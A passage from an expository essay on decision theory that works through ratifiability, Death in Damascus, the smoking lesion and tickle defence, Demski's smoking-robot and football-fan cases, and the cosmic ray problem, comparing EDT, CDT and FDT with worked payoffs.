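Very little foresight is enough to produce this reversal. Suppose the predictor foresees a fraction f of slips and otherwise behaves as in the first table. An agent that decides on one box but takes both can expect $1,000 + $990,000 × (1 − f), which is less than $990,000 when f is above 1/990. An agent that decides on both but takes one can expect $10,000 + $990,000 × f, which exceeds $11,000 when f is above 1/990. Which choice is ratifiable therefore depends on whether the predictor would foresee more than one slip in 990, even if the agent slips only once in a billion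 decisions, which is so rare that slips have almost no effect on the expected payoff of either decision.

### Slips that carry evidence

Jeffrey learned of this difficulty from Bas van Fraassen, in a version with two prisoners who think alike. If both confess, each serves four years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Each prisoner is nearly certain that the other will choose as he does, so staying silent has the higher evidential value. But confessing shortens his sentence whatever the other does.

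If slips are independent, only confessing is ratifiable, which is the answer Jeffrey wanted. A prisoner who has decided to confess expects the other to confess too, so he would serve ten years instead of four if he slipped into silence. If he has decided to stay silent, he expects the other to stay silent, and he would go free if he slipped into confessing.

Van Fraassen supposed instead that anything that stopped one prisoner from confessing would probably stop the other too. A prisoner who decided to confess but found himself silent could expect the other to be silent as well, and so expect to serve one year instead of four. In this case, only silence is ratifiable. Jeffrey still thought that the prisoners should confess, and conceded in the new edition that his rule gives the right answer in many such cases but "alas! not all".

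Sobel finds van Fraassen's version possible but far-fetched, since a stroke or a truth drug is unlikely to affect both prisoners at once. It would be less far-fetched with two machines on the same power supply. Sobel's own counterexample involves only one person. A man at the cinema would love some popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out, so he has decided not to go to the lobby. He also believes that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, when and only when there is popcorn, and that he will go if and only if the signal influences him.

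If he decided to go, he would be nearly sure there was popcorn. An accident, such as being hit by a truck, might still stop him, but it would give him no evidence about the popcorn. Going is therefore ratifiable. If he decides not to go and then finds himself walking to the lobby, the most likely explanation is that the signal has overridden his decision, which means there is popcorn. Walking on then looks better than staying in his seat, so not going isn't ratifiable. Yet he is nearly sure there is no popcorn, and Sobel thinks the only sensible thing for him to do is stay where he is.

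Only one of the two kinds of slip carries evidence here, so asking whether slips in general are independent isn't enough. Joyce reports that Jeffrey assumed that knowing one's choice screens off any misleading evidence from the act. The "tickle defence" of evidential decision theory rests on the same assumption, applied to an agent's awareness of its own inclinations.

### Ratifiability without slips

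Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, defines ratifiability in a way that doesn't need slips. The agent works out what it would believe about the hidden states if it performed a, and uses those beliefs to score every alternative. A choice a is then ratifiable when, for every b:

Σₛ P(s | A = a) × U(a, s) ≥ Σₛ P(s | A = a) × U(b, s)

In Newcomb's problem, the comparison is again between $990,000 for one box and $991,000 for two, but now it makes no difference whether the predictor foresees slips. In the cinema example, going and not going are both ratifiable, and a causal agent can choose between them using its present belief that there is no popcorn.

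The disadvantage is that the agent has to separate its acts from the states they don't influence, which requires the causal judgment that Jeffrey wanted to avoid. Skyrms points out that an agent that has made this separation can simply maximise causal expected utility. He thinks ratifiability matters more for the questions it raises about deliberation and for its connection with game theory. In the correlated equilibria of the previous section, for example, each player's instruction is ratifiable, because once she learns it she has no reason to do anything else.

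Shin (1991), in *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs*, also replaces the slip, in this case with beliefs about what would happen if the agent did something that it will not in fact do. Shin formalises Jeffrey's idea and shows that a theory of these counterfactual beliefs leads to the same structure more directly. As a consequence, suitable formal versions of causal decision theory and Bayesian decision theory, the tradition in which Jeffrey worked, coincide under certain restrictions on the agent's beliefs.

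An example from Skyrms shows that some restriction is necessary. A "nice demon" predicts which of two acts an agent will perform and rewards the agent if the prediction is correct, paying 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. The agent is certain that the demon is right. Throughout deliberation, the evidential values of the two acts are 1 and 2. But if the agent settles on the first act, it becomes certain that the demon predicted that act, and the causal value of switching to the second is 0. Both acts are ratifiable, yet evidential and causal decision theory still rank them differently at the moment of decision. Skyrms uses this case to prove that no coherent and continuous process of deliberation can bring the two theories into agreement from every starting point.

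### Death in Damascus

Sometimes no single act is ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978, a man must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted where he will be and is waiting for him there. Suppose that survival is worth $1,000,000 to the man and that fleeing costs $1,000:

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
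|---|---|---|
| Man stays | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Man flees | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

An evidential agent that trusts Death's predictions expects to die in either city, so it stays in Damascus and saves $1,000. A causal agent can't settle on a choice, because once it decides to stay, it believes that Death is in Damascus and prefers to flee, and once it decides to flee, it prefers to stay.

Under Jeffrey's definition, too, neither choice is ratifiable if Death foresees only decisions. If Death also foresees slips, staying becomes ratifiable, because a man who decided to stay but ended up in Aleppo by accident would meet Death there and be $1,000 poorer.

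A causal agent can, however, reach a stable belief about what it will do. Let p be its probability that it will stay. If it is sure that Death's prediction is right, p is also its probability that Death is in Damascus. Then:

value of staying = $1,000,000 × (1 − p)

value of fleeing = $999,000 × p − $1,000 × (1 − p) = $1,000,000 × p − $1,000

Staying and fleeing are each worth $499,500 when $2,000,000 × p = $1,001,000, where p is the agent's probability that it will stay, so p = 50.05%. Fleeing looks better when p is higher than this, and staying looks better when it is lower. Deliberation therefore pushes p back to 50.05%, but that belief doesn't determine which city the agent should choose.

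Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, concludes that the agent should randomise. He describes someone at this kind of fixed point as having reasoned himself into becoming a chance device. He assumes that Death can predict which mixed strategy the agent adopts but not the outcome of the draw. An agent that knows its mixed strategy then learns nothing about Death from which city it ends up in, so evidential and causal calculations agree about the two cities.

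Harper treats Death as an opponent who wants the man to do as badly as possible and would exploit any lean towards one city. The best mixture against such an opponent is exactly 50:50, even when the man slightly prefers Damascus. In the dollar version, a fair coin gives him an expected $499,500 wherever Death is waiting. If Death's chance of being in each city instead matches the man's chance of going there, the ratifiable mixture gives staying a probability of 50.05%.

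Accidental randomness also helps. If the man decides to stay but has a 5% chance of ending up in Aleppo by a mistake Death can't foresee, his expected payoff is $49,950 instead of nothing.

### When a ratifiable choice exists

Harper proposes that agents choose the ratifiable option with the highest causal expected utility. One objection is that the only ratifiable option may be a poor one. In a case from *Back to ratificationism?*, the only ratifiable option is to open neither of two boxes and collect 1 cent, although opening either box is sure to pay at least a dollar.

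Harper discusses a similar case of Skyrms's, in which an agent picks one of three shells after a very good predictor has placed the money:

| | Expected shell 1 | Expected shell 2 | Expected shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent picks shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Agent picks shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Agent picks shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

Shell 1 is the only ratifiable pure choice, and it pays 10 cents. Harper replies that a mixture of shells 2 and 3 is also ratifiable. The two shells have equal expected payoffs, $73.33 each, when the agent picks shell 2 two-thirds of the time.

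Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, uses the same kind of definition as Harper and Skyrms and proves that a ratifiable act always exists under two conditions. Randomising must be free, so that the outcome of a mixture is just the corresponding mixture of outcomes. It must also carry no evidence of its own. If an agent performs a with probability α and b otherwise, its beliefs about the hidden state must be the weighted average of its beliefs given each act:

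P(s | mixture) = α × P(s | a) + (1 − α) × P(s | b)

For each mixture, Halpern considers which mixtures would look best to an agent that had performed it. A fixed-point theorem of the kind used to prove that Nash equilibria exist then guarantees that at least one mixture would look best, or tied for best, to an agent that had performed that same mixture.

Halpern gives an example in which the second condition fails. A predictor puts $1,000 in a red box if it expects the agent to choose a blue one, and in the blue box if it expects the agent to choose red. If the predictor can't detect randomising, tossing a fair coin is ratifiable. But if it puts the money in the red box whenever it expects the agent to randomise, nothing is ratifiable, because an agent that decides to randomise would rather take red outright, one that decides on red would rather take blue, and one that decides on blue would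 rather take red.

Charging for randomisation can also leave an agent with no ratifiable act. If tossing the coin costs even a cent, an agent that plans to toss it would do better to pick either box without tossing. Harper calls cases with no ratifiable act "genuinely pathological" and accepts that causal decision theory makes no recommendation in them. Halpern disagrees that they are pathological, because randomising takes mental effort and a charge for it is not strange.

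Halpern sides with Joyce, who argued in 2012 that the agent should take the act that causal decision theory favours on its present beliefs, even if it regrets it later. Skyrms similarly suggests that an agent who sees that none of its options is ratifiable may as well ignore ratifiability and take the option with the highest current expected utility. On this advice, a man who is 60% confident that Death is in Damascus should flee, even though he knows he will regret the decision as soon as he makes it.

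### What Jeffrey concluded

Jeffrey gave up ratifiability as a solution to Newcomb's problem. In *Chapter 4*, an undated later chapter on decision, he writes that the criterion "proved to break down in certain cases" and argues that Newcomb problems aren't real decision problems. In a real one, he says, the probability of each state given each act stays fixed while the agent makes up its mind. He uses a model of Newcomb's problem to show how these probabilities can change during deliberation.

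The agent and the predictor each draw a ticket from the same urn, which contains tickets marked "one box" and "two boxes" in an unknown proportion. The agent's ticket is its choice and the predictor's ticket is the prediction. If every proportion is initially equally likely, the probability of a one-box prediction is 2/3 when the agent draws "one box" and 1/3 when it draws "two boxes". One-boxing therefore has the higher evidential value.

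As the agent becomes surer of what it will draw, it also becomes surer of what is in the urn, and its own ticket becomes weaker evidence about the predictor's. When it is about 99.9% sure of its choice, the two probabilities differ by only 0.001 and the options are tied. Beyond that point, two-boxing is better. But Jeffrey thinks that such an agent has no decision left to make and is finding out what the urn's contents have already determined.

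Joyce rejects the claim that these probabilities must stay fixed during deliberation, and still regards Newcomb problems as a difficulty for Jeffrey's theory.

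## The smoking lesion and the smoking robots

Jeffrey hoped that knowing one's own choice would screen off misleading evidence from the act. Philosophers often test this hope on the smoking lesion problem, which has no predictor. In this problem, a lesion in an artery makes people love smoking and gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. An agent knows all this, but doesn't know whether she has the lesion, and has to decide whether to smoke.

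Yudkowsky and Soares put numbers on the problem. Fatal cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose also that half the population has the lesion, half the population smokes, and 80% of smokers but only 20% of non-smokers have the lesion. A smoker then has a 20.6% chance of escaping cancer and a non-smoker has a 79.4% chance. The two theories score the options as follows:

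| | Smoking | Refraining |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | $207,000 | $794,000 |
| CDT | $501,000 | $500,000 |

The lesion is a hidden state that influences both the act and the payoff. An EDT agent refrains from smoking whenever the cancer rate among smokers exceeds the rate among non-smokers by more than 0.1 percentage points. A CDT agent smokes regardless of these rates, because smoking adds $1,000 with or without the lesion.

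As far as Neal knows, everyone accepts that the agent should smoke. Opinion is divided on Newcomb's problem, although it has the same structure. Something the act can't change settles whether the agent gets $1,000,000, and the agent then decides whether to take a sure $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares show a difference between the problems by imagining a CDT agent that can bind itself in advance. It would commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes the prediction, but it would refuse to commit to not smoking, however early the commitment took effect. Their FDT agent one-boxes and smokes, because the predictor has a model of its decision procedure and the lesion doesn't.

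### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a careful EDT agent would smoke too. In his view, a common cause such as the lesion can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she pays attention to these, she will notice a craving (the "tickle") before she acts, and she can already infer from it that she probably has the lesion.

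Suppose everyone with the craving smokes and nobody else does. An agent who notices the craving then gives herself an 80% chance of having the lesion, and a 20.6% chance of escaping cancer whether she smokes or not. Refraining is worth $206,000 and smoking $207,000, so she smokes.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument formally. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, and C the common cause. If C affects the act only through T, then:

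P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C)

It follows that, once the agent knows T, her act is no evidence about C. It is then no evidence about the state S that C produces, which here is cancer:

P(S | A, T) = P(S | T)

This argument also relies on screening off, but uses the agent's beliefs and desires where Jeffrey used the final decision. It also leads an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

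The defence needs an agent with very good self-knowledge. *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* argues that real people are often unsure what they believe and want, for example in a sudden crisis. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, tries to avoid assuming complete self-knowledge at the outset by modelling how the agent reaches it through deliberation. Khan finds that this works in Newcomb's problem, where deliberation ends in two-boxing whatever the details. But in a version of Death in Damascus where fleeing carries a penalty, the outcome depends on how the agent's growing self-knowledge weakens the correlation.

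Self-knowledge also doesn't help when the correlation is perfect. In a case from *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), an honest and all-knowing predictor tells the agent that either she has the lesion and will smoke, or she doesn't have it and won't. An EDT agent refrains, however well she knows her own desires, because refraining would guarantee that she doesn't have the lesion.

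Neal finds the tickle defence "perhaps too clever" and suspects that people who would smoke are simply reasoning causally. He also cites the philosopher Arif Ahmed's remark that an agent who can feel the tickle isn't facing a real smoking lesion problem. If EDT and CDT then agree, the case can't help anyone choose between them.

### Where the lesion acts

Neal describes a version without a tickle. Everyone wants to smoke but wants far more strongly to avoid cancer, and everyone knows that smoking is harmless but correlated with cancer. Interviewers find no difference between the beliefs and desires of smokers and non-smokers. The lesion must therefore affect how people reason, perhaps by inclining them towards CDT.

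Eells and Ahmed both rejected this possibility. Eells argued that a common cause can't change which decision rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that this assumes nobody makes mistakes about decision theory, whereas the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that many careful people do. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also cause smoking in people who had never heard of the correlation, for whom the choice of decision theory would make no difference. Neal responds by stipulating that everyone has heard of it.

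In this version, deciding to smoke is the agent's first sign that she has the lesion, so under EDT she should refrain. Neal thinks she should still smoke. He compares her to someone who notices that rational people get cancer more often than irrational people. That person would have no reason to expect acting irrationally to protect her.

Another objection is that the original problem is inconsistent. Suppose everyone follows EDT and has the same beliefs and desires. If they take smoking as evidence of cancer, nobody smokes, with or without the lesion, so smoking isn't correlated with the lesion. But if smoking were no evidence of cancer, they would all smoke. Sjölander uses a causal diagram to make a related point. What an EDT or CDT agent does depends entirely on its decision theory and its model of the world, so a lesion that affects neither of these can influence smoking only if some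 people follow neither EDT nor CDT.

Sjölander also proves that a population taught CDT does at least as well as one taught EDT, provided the agents' models are accurate and the choice of theory affects their welfare only through their acts. But if nobody in the EDT population smokes, that population has no cancer rate among smokers, so an accurate model of it can't include one.

The inconsistency disappears if the lesion acts after the decision. Suppose that 40% of the time it makes people smoke after they have decided not to, and that everyone decides not to smoke. Then all smokers have the lesion. An EDT agent that scores acts values smoking at $11,000 and refraining at $622,500. It therefore decides not to smoke, and the correlation between smoking and the lesion persists.

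But the decision is not evidence of the lesion, because people decide the same way with or without it. Deciding to smoke is worth $501,000. Deciding to refrain is worth $500,200, including the chance of smoking by accident. An EDT agent that scores decisions therefore decides to smoke. The agent that scores acts makes a mistake because it applies the cancer rate among people who smoke by accident to people who smoke on purpose.

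### Robots that don't know what they want

In 2017 Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of artificial agents, looked for a version of the smoking lesion problem in which a hidden cause acts before the decision and a population of EDT agents still produces the correlation. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* starts from a possible justification of CDT. If an agent could condition on every input to its decision, EDT and CDT would agree. Real agents can't observe all of them, and CDT may help by removing the correlations that full self-knowledge would have screened off.

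Demski's hidden input is the agent's own utility function, which measures how much the agent values each outcome. The agents are robots with two parts. One part holds the robot's beliefs, and the other combines those beliefs with the utility function to score each act. The first part can't observe the second and has no information about the utility function, so there is no tickle. The robot can learn about its preferences only from what it does.

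There are equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers gain 10 from smoking, while the others lose 1, the cost of getting something to smoke. Any robot loses 100 if it is destroyed. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. The robots know all this but can't see the list.

| | Destroyed | Spared |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
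| Smoke-lover refrains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot refrains | −100 | 0 |

A smoke-lover is never spared, but it has to consider that outcome because it doesn't know its type. Every robot also explores by smoking with at least a small probability ε, so some robots of each type always smoke.

Suppose all the robots follow EDT. If smoke-lovers smoked only when exploring, smoking would be no evidence of a robot's type. A smoke-lover would then value smoking at 10 − 50 = −40 and refraining at −50, so it would want to smoke. But if smoke-lovers almost always smoked, a robot that smoked would almost certainly be destroyed. Smoking would be worth about −90 and refraining about 0, so a smoke-lover would want to refrain.

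The equilibrium is in between. Let smoke-lovers smoke with probability kε and the others with probability ε. The chance that a robot is a smoke-lover, given that it smokes, is:

kε / (kε + ε) = k / (k + 1)

When ε is small, nearly all robots of both types refrain, so a robot that refrains still has about a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover. For a smoke-lover, the two options are therefore worth:

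value of smoking = 10 − 100 × k / (k + 1)

value of refraining = −50

These are equal when k / (k + 1) = 0.6, so k = 1.5. If ε is 1%, about 15 in every 1,000 smoke-lovers smoke, as do 10 in every 1,000 of the others, so 60% of the smokers are smoke-lovers. At these rates, smoking and refraining are both worth about −50 to a smoke-lover. The other robots value smoking at −61 and smoke only when exploring. If smoke-lovers smoked any more often, the bad news would outweigh the pleasure and they would stop. Demski suggests that a little noise in the robots' calculations could produce this mixture of smoking and refraining.

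A commenter on the post worked out the equilibrium for other populations and checked it with a simulation. If a fraction n of the robots are smoke-lovers and n is below 0.9, then:

k = 1 + 1 / (9n − 10n²)

When smoke-lovers make up 10% or 80% of the population, they smoke 2.25 times as often as the others. When they make up more than 90%, they smoke at a substantial rate that no longer depends on ε. For example, they smoke about 53% of the time when they make up 95% of the population.

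A CDT smoke-lover treats its chance of destruction as fixed at 50% and compares −40 for smoking with −50 for refraining, so it smokes. The hunter destroys every smoke-lover under either theory. The CDT smoke-lovers end up with −90, while nearly all the EDT smoke-lovers end up with −100. Demski adds that choosing a policy in advance wouldn't help the EDT robots, since they know no more about their type when they act than they did at the start.

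Demski admits that this is a bad way to design an agent, but thinks it a plausible extrapolation of current AI systems and a fair model of how little people know about their own values. Another commenter tried to get the same result from a better-designed agent. The agent can attempt a mission, gaining 100 if it succeeds and losing 1,000 if it fails. It initially puts its chance of success at 50%, but by giving up 10 it can run a computation that will revise this to 1% or 99%. Running the computation first has an expected value of 34.5, while trying without it has an expected value of −450. The commenter argued that an EDT agent would usually run the computation but sometimes try without it. If agents always ran it first, trying would be a sign that the chance of success was 99%, so skipping the computation would look attractive. Demski replied that an EDT agent conditions on everything it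 knows, including the fact that it hasn't run the computation. The commenter later agreed that the example had conflated acting with computing.

### Treutlein's reversed payoffs

Johannes Treutlein replied to Demski that not knowing one's own utility function can make CDT go wrong just as badly. In his version, the robots don't mind being destroyed. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 units of utility, but it later makes the robot so ill that it loses 100, unless the hunter destroys it first.

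| | Destroyed | Spared |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | +10 | −90 |
| Smoke-lover refrains | 0 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −100 | −100 |
| Other robot refrains | 0 | 0 |

The hunter still destroys every smoke-lover, so a smoke-lover that smokes is certain to gain 10. But a CDT smoke-lover assigns only a 50% probability to being a smoke-lover, so it values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and refrains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers would choose to smoke. If it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover and the hunter will destroy it, so smoking is worth +10.

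If the robots explore, this argument depends on whether smoke-lovers already smoke. Smoking is worth more than 0 to an EDT smoke-lover only if more than 90% of smokers are smoke-lovers. If smoke-lovers smoke only when exploring, 50% of smokers are smoke-lovers, and the EDT robot gets −40 as well. Both smoking and not smoking can therefore persist among EDT smoke-lovers.

One commenter defended CDT by retelling the case as a story about a magic sword. The sword helps good people do heroic deeds, which a good person values at 10, and makes evil people itch for the rest of their lives, which an evil person values at -100. People don't know whether they are good or evil. A good person who lives where half the population is evil seems right to leave the sword alone. If she felt a warm glow at the thought of wielding it, she could infer that she was good, but the problem rules out such introspection.

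This defence is convincing if a robot should be judged only on its beliefs. But the robot as a whole has more information than its beliefs contain, since its utility function already shapes its choice. The EDT robot benefits from this information without looking at its own preferences.

Treutlein thought the real problem was how the robots calculate. An EDT smoke-lover calculates the probability that it isn't a smoke-lover, then scores that possibility with a smoke-lover's utilities. Treutlein pointed out that it could instead score each possibility with the utilities it would have if that possibility were true. All robots would then do the same calculation and make the same choice, so they could learn nothing about their type from their acts.

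This removes the disagreement between EDT and CDT, but it would lead some robots to choose against their own interests. With Demski's payoffs, smoking would be worth −45.5 and refraining −50, so every robot would smoke, including those that dislike it. With Treutlein's payoffs, smoking would be worth −45, so every robot would refrain, including those that would gain from smoking.

Demski first tried to handle both cases by scoring each act by its "gain". A robot supposes that it performs an act, updates its beliefs accordingly, and calculates how much better that act is than the alternative under those beliefs. With Demski's payoffs, a smoke-lover's gain is +10 for smoking and −10 for refraining, so it smokes. With Treutlein's payoffs, the gain from smoking is again +10. But Treutlein showed that the gain from refraining is 90 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | refrains). A robot that refrains has at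 most a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover, so this gain is at least 40, and the robot refrains and misses the 10 from smoking.

With two options, this rule gives the same ranking as an earlier rule from Wedgwood's *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*. Within each hidden state, Wedgwood measures how far each option is above or below the options' average, then weights the results by the probability of each state given the act. His rule recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It also gives the answer he wants in a case of Andy Egan's, in which a button kills all psychopaths and the agent is virtually certain that only a psychopath would press it. If she thinks she is unlikely to be a psychopath, CDT recommends pressing the button, while Wedgwood's rule recommends not pressing it.

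With more than two options, adding absurd ones that nobody would take can change the average, and so change which of the sensible options ranks highest. Wedgwood also considers only agents who are virtually certain to do what they choose.

### The absent-minded football fan

Demski later came up with a more everyday case in which CDT ignores useful evidence. A football fan can never remember which team is his favourite, but he knows that when he buys something on impulse, he almost always picks the right team. He would love to own his team's mug and would hate any other. He is in a shop that sells mugs for several teams.

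Suppose there are five teams, the right mug is worth 10, a wrong one is worth −10, and his impulse purchases are right 95% of the time. Under EDT, buying the mug he reaches for is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. CDT treats his favourite team as a hidden cause of the purchase and cuts the link between them. Each mug then has a one-in-five chance of being right and is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6, so a fan who follows CDT doesn't buy one.

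This case could be inconsistent in the same way as the smoking lesion, since it isn't obvious how a fan who really follows EDT or CDT could act on an impulse. Demski solves this by adding a tiny bonus to the calculated value of anything associated with the favourite team. An EDT fan otherwise values the mugs equally, so the bonus makes him pick the right one. For a CDT fan, the bonus is too small to make any mug worth buying.

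In Demski's view, EDT goes wrong with the smoking robots because it treats evidence as influence, and CDT goes wrong with the fan because it discards the evidence along with the influence. He proposed a rule in which the agent first updates its beliefs about the hidden state, using its chosen act as evidence, and then compares interventions. A choice passes if no alternative is better under those beliefs.

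Demski soon recognised this as the ratifiability condition that Jeffrey introduced. It matches Skyrms's version, which doesn't need slips. An act that passes is a fixed point of the rule, meaning that an agent which expects to perform it has no reason to switch. Some problems have several:

| Agent | Choices that pass |
|---|---|
| Fan with five mugs to choose from | Buying any one mug; buying nothing |
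| Smoke-lover with Demski's payoffs | Smoking |
| Smoke-lover with Treutlein's payoffs | Smoking; refraining |
| Other robot with either set of payoffs | Refraining |

If the fan expects to buy a particular mug, he is 95% sure it is the right one and has no reason to swap it for another. If he expects to buy nothing, he has no idea which mug is right, so buying nothing is the best he can do. Similarly, with Treutlein's payoffs, a smoke-lover that expects to smoke believes the hunter will destroy it, so it is willing to smoke. One that expects to refrain thinks the hunter may spare it, so it considers smoking too dangerous.

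The rule therefore allows the better choice in all these cases, but doesn't always select it. Demski found that fixing this by picking the fixed point with the highest expected value brings back EDT's mistake. Suppose smoke-lovers with Treutlein's payoffs also hate being smoke-lovers, which lowers their payoffs by 1,000. A robot that expects to smoke is sure it is a smoke-lover, so this fixed point is worth −990. If smoke-lovers normally refrain, a robot that expects to refrain has about a 50% chance of being one, so the other fixed point is worth about −500. The robot would refrain to avoid learning that it is a smoke-lover, even though smoking doesn't affect whether it is one.

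Demski then tried using CDT to choose between the fixed points. But CDT needs beliefs to start from, and each fixed point comes with its own beliefs, under which it is the best choice. He concluded that choosing between fixed points repeats the original problem of choosing between acts.

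## The Cosmic Ray Problem

An agent's expectations about her own choice can trap her even in a simple problem. In a case from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do "the opposite of what she would have done otherwise". If she learns this has happened, she has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

Taking the $100 seems obviously right. Yudkowsky and Soares use the case to answer a common defence of EDT. An EDT agent that is certain to take the $1 can't put a value on taking the $100. Defenders reply that no agent should be so certain, since a stray cosmic ray could strike its brain and make it take the $100. Here, that tiny chance does let the agent put a value on taking the $100, but the value is badly misleading.

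### How the trap closes

Suppose Eve, Yudkowsky and Soares's EDT agent, is sure she will decide on the $1. She can then get the $100 only if a ray reverses her decision, so taking the $100 would mean a $1,000 bill and a net loss of $900. Taking the $1 gains her $1, so she takes it, as she expected.

If Eve is instead sure she will decide to take the $100, she would take the $1 only if a cosmic ray had struck. Taking the $1 is therefore worth −$999 and taking the $100 is worth $100, so she takes the $100, and her expectation is again correct.

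Unlike in the smoking lesion problem, Eve's beliefs here are accurate even if everyone follows EDT. On the rare occasions when Eve favours the $1 but ends up with the $100, a ray really has struck and she loses $900. Yet she forgoes about $99 every time she chooses.

Evidence can also make an act look better than it is. In another example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Anyone who picks up the $1 bill probably has a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. Learning that she had picked up the $1 bill might therefore be good news for the agent, but if she picked it up without such a reason, she would be $99 worse off.

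How certain must Eve be before she falls into the trap? Let p be the probability of a ray and q her probability that she will decide on the $100. She takes the $100 if she decides on it and no ray strikes, or if she decides on the $1 and a ray does strike. So:

P(ray | takes $100) = (1 − q)p / [q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p]

P(ray | takes $1) = qp / [qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)]

Each act is worth the money taken minus $1,000 times the probability of a ray given that act. Eve therefore prefers the $1 only if taking the $100 makes a ray at least 9.9 percentage points more likely than taking the $1 does. If p is one in a million, the value of taking the $100 depends on q as follows:

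| Probability that she decides on $100 | Probability of a ray if she takes $100 | Value of taking $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −$900 |
| 1 in a million | 50% | −$400 |
| 9.1 in a million | 9.9% | $1 |
| 100 in a million | 1% | $90 |
| 50% | 0.0001% | $100 |

Taking the $1 is worth almost exactly $1 in every row. Eve therefore falls into the trap only if she thinks the probability that she would decide on the $100 is less than about nine in a million. If she is undecided, neither act is evidence of a ray, and she takes the $100.

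When the probability p of a ray is small, the threshold is about 9.1p, so Eve falls into the trap more easily when rays are more frequent. She takes the $1 whenever q is below about 8% if a ray strikes 1% of the time, and below about 28% if it strikes 5% of the time.

At the threshold, Eve is indifferent, but she is unlikely to stay there. When she decides on the $100 more often, that choice becomes weaker evidence of a ray. A rate slightly above the threshold therefore encourages her to take the $100 every time, and a rate slightly below it encourages her never to take it. Among Demski's smoking robots, by contrast, the smoke-lovers kept to a steady rate because smoking became worse news as they smoked more.

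Few people are 99.999% sure of a choice before they have thought about it, but a program could be if it had made the same choice millions of times or could read its own code. One commenter on Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a post about bets that exploit causal agents, defends EDT by arguing that an agent has a faulty model of the world if it is very confident that it will do one thing and then does another. But Eve takes the $1, as she expected, so her model isn't faulty in that way. The commenter also acknowledges that EDT makes the model's task circular, because the choice it has to predict depends on the prediction.

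### Evaluating the decision

The trap disappears if Eve evaluates her decision instead of her act. A ray is equally likely whichever option she decides on, so the values are:

value of deciding on $100 = (1 − p) × $100 + p × ($1 − $1,000) = 100 − 1,099p

value of deciding on $1 = (1 − p) × $1 + p × ($100 − $1,000) = 1 − 901p

The difference is 99 × (1 − 2p), so deciding on the $100 is better whenever p is below one half. When p is one in a million, deciding on the $100 is worth $99.999 and deciding on the $1 is worth $0.999. The check-up costs $1,000 × p on average either way, so it cancels out. This leaves the $99 difference between the prizes, multiplied by 1 − 2p, the same factor that applied to the worker's two buttons.

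Eve's probability q doesn't appear in these formulas, but it still has to be above zero. A ray could make her take the $100, but it wouldn't make her decide to. If she is certain she won't decide to take it, the expected payoff given that decision is undefined, just as the expected payoff of taking the $100 would be without the ray.

The trap can also arise for an EDT agent that evaluates decisions rather than actions. Suppose Eve would decide on the $100 only if a fault had disrupted her reasoning, and that this fault also led to a $1,000 bill. Deciding on the $100 would then be evidence of the fault and the bill, so the agent would avoid that decision.

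Yudkowsky and Soares's CDT agent, Carl, and their FDT agent, Fiona, both take the $100, though they reach this choice by different calculations. If someone warned them that they only ever take the $100 when a ray has struck, they would take it anyway, which would make the warning false.

Carl intervenes on his act, so he leaves the probability of a ray at p whichever amount he takes, and the $100 always looks $99 better. Fiona intervenes on the output of her decision procedure, and a ray can still reverse the act that follows. Her calculation matches the one for decisions above, and a causal agent that intervened on its decision would get the same figures.

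| | Value of $100 | Value of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| EDT scoring acts, sure of deciding on $1 | −900 | 1 |
| EDT scoring acts, sure of deciding on $100 | 100 | −999 |
| CDT scoring acts | 100 − 1,000p | 1 − 1,000p |
| FDT, or CDT scoring decisions | 100 − 1,099p | 1 − 901p |

Carl and Fiona would decide differently if rays were common. If a ray reversed 90% of decisions, deciding on the $100 would be worth −$889.10 and deciding on the $1 would be worth −$809.90. Fiona would decide on the $1, expecting to end up with the $100. Carl would still decide on the $100 and usually end up with the $1.

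Fiona's approach also determines what counts as her decision if the ray strikes while she is still thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent to a calculator working out 6288 + 1048. A cosmic ray might change the number on the display, but the sum is still 7336. Similarly, a ray can change what Fiona's brain does without changing what her decision procedure, as a mathematical function, would output. Someone who regards her decision as whatever conclusion she actually reaches would say that the ray corrupts the decision, which her hand then carries out faithfully. Knowing that conclusion wouldn't help her tell whether a ray had struck.

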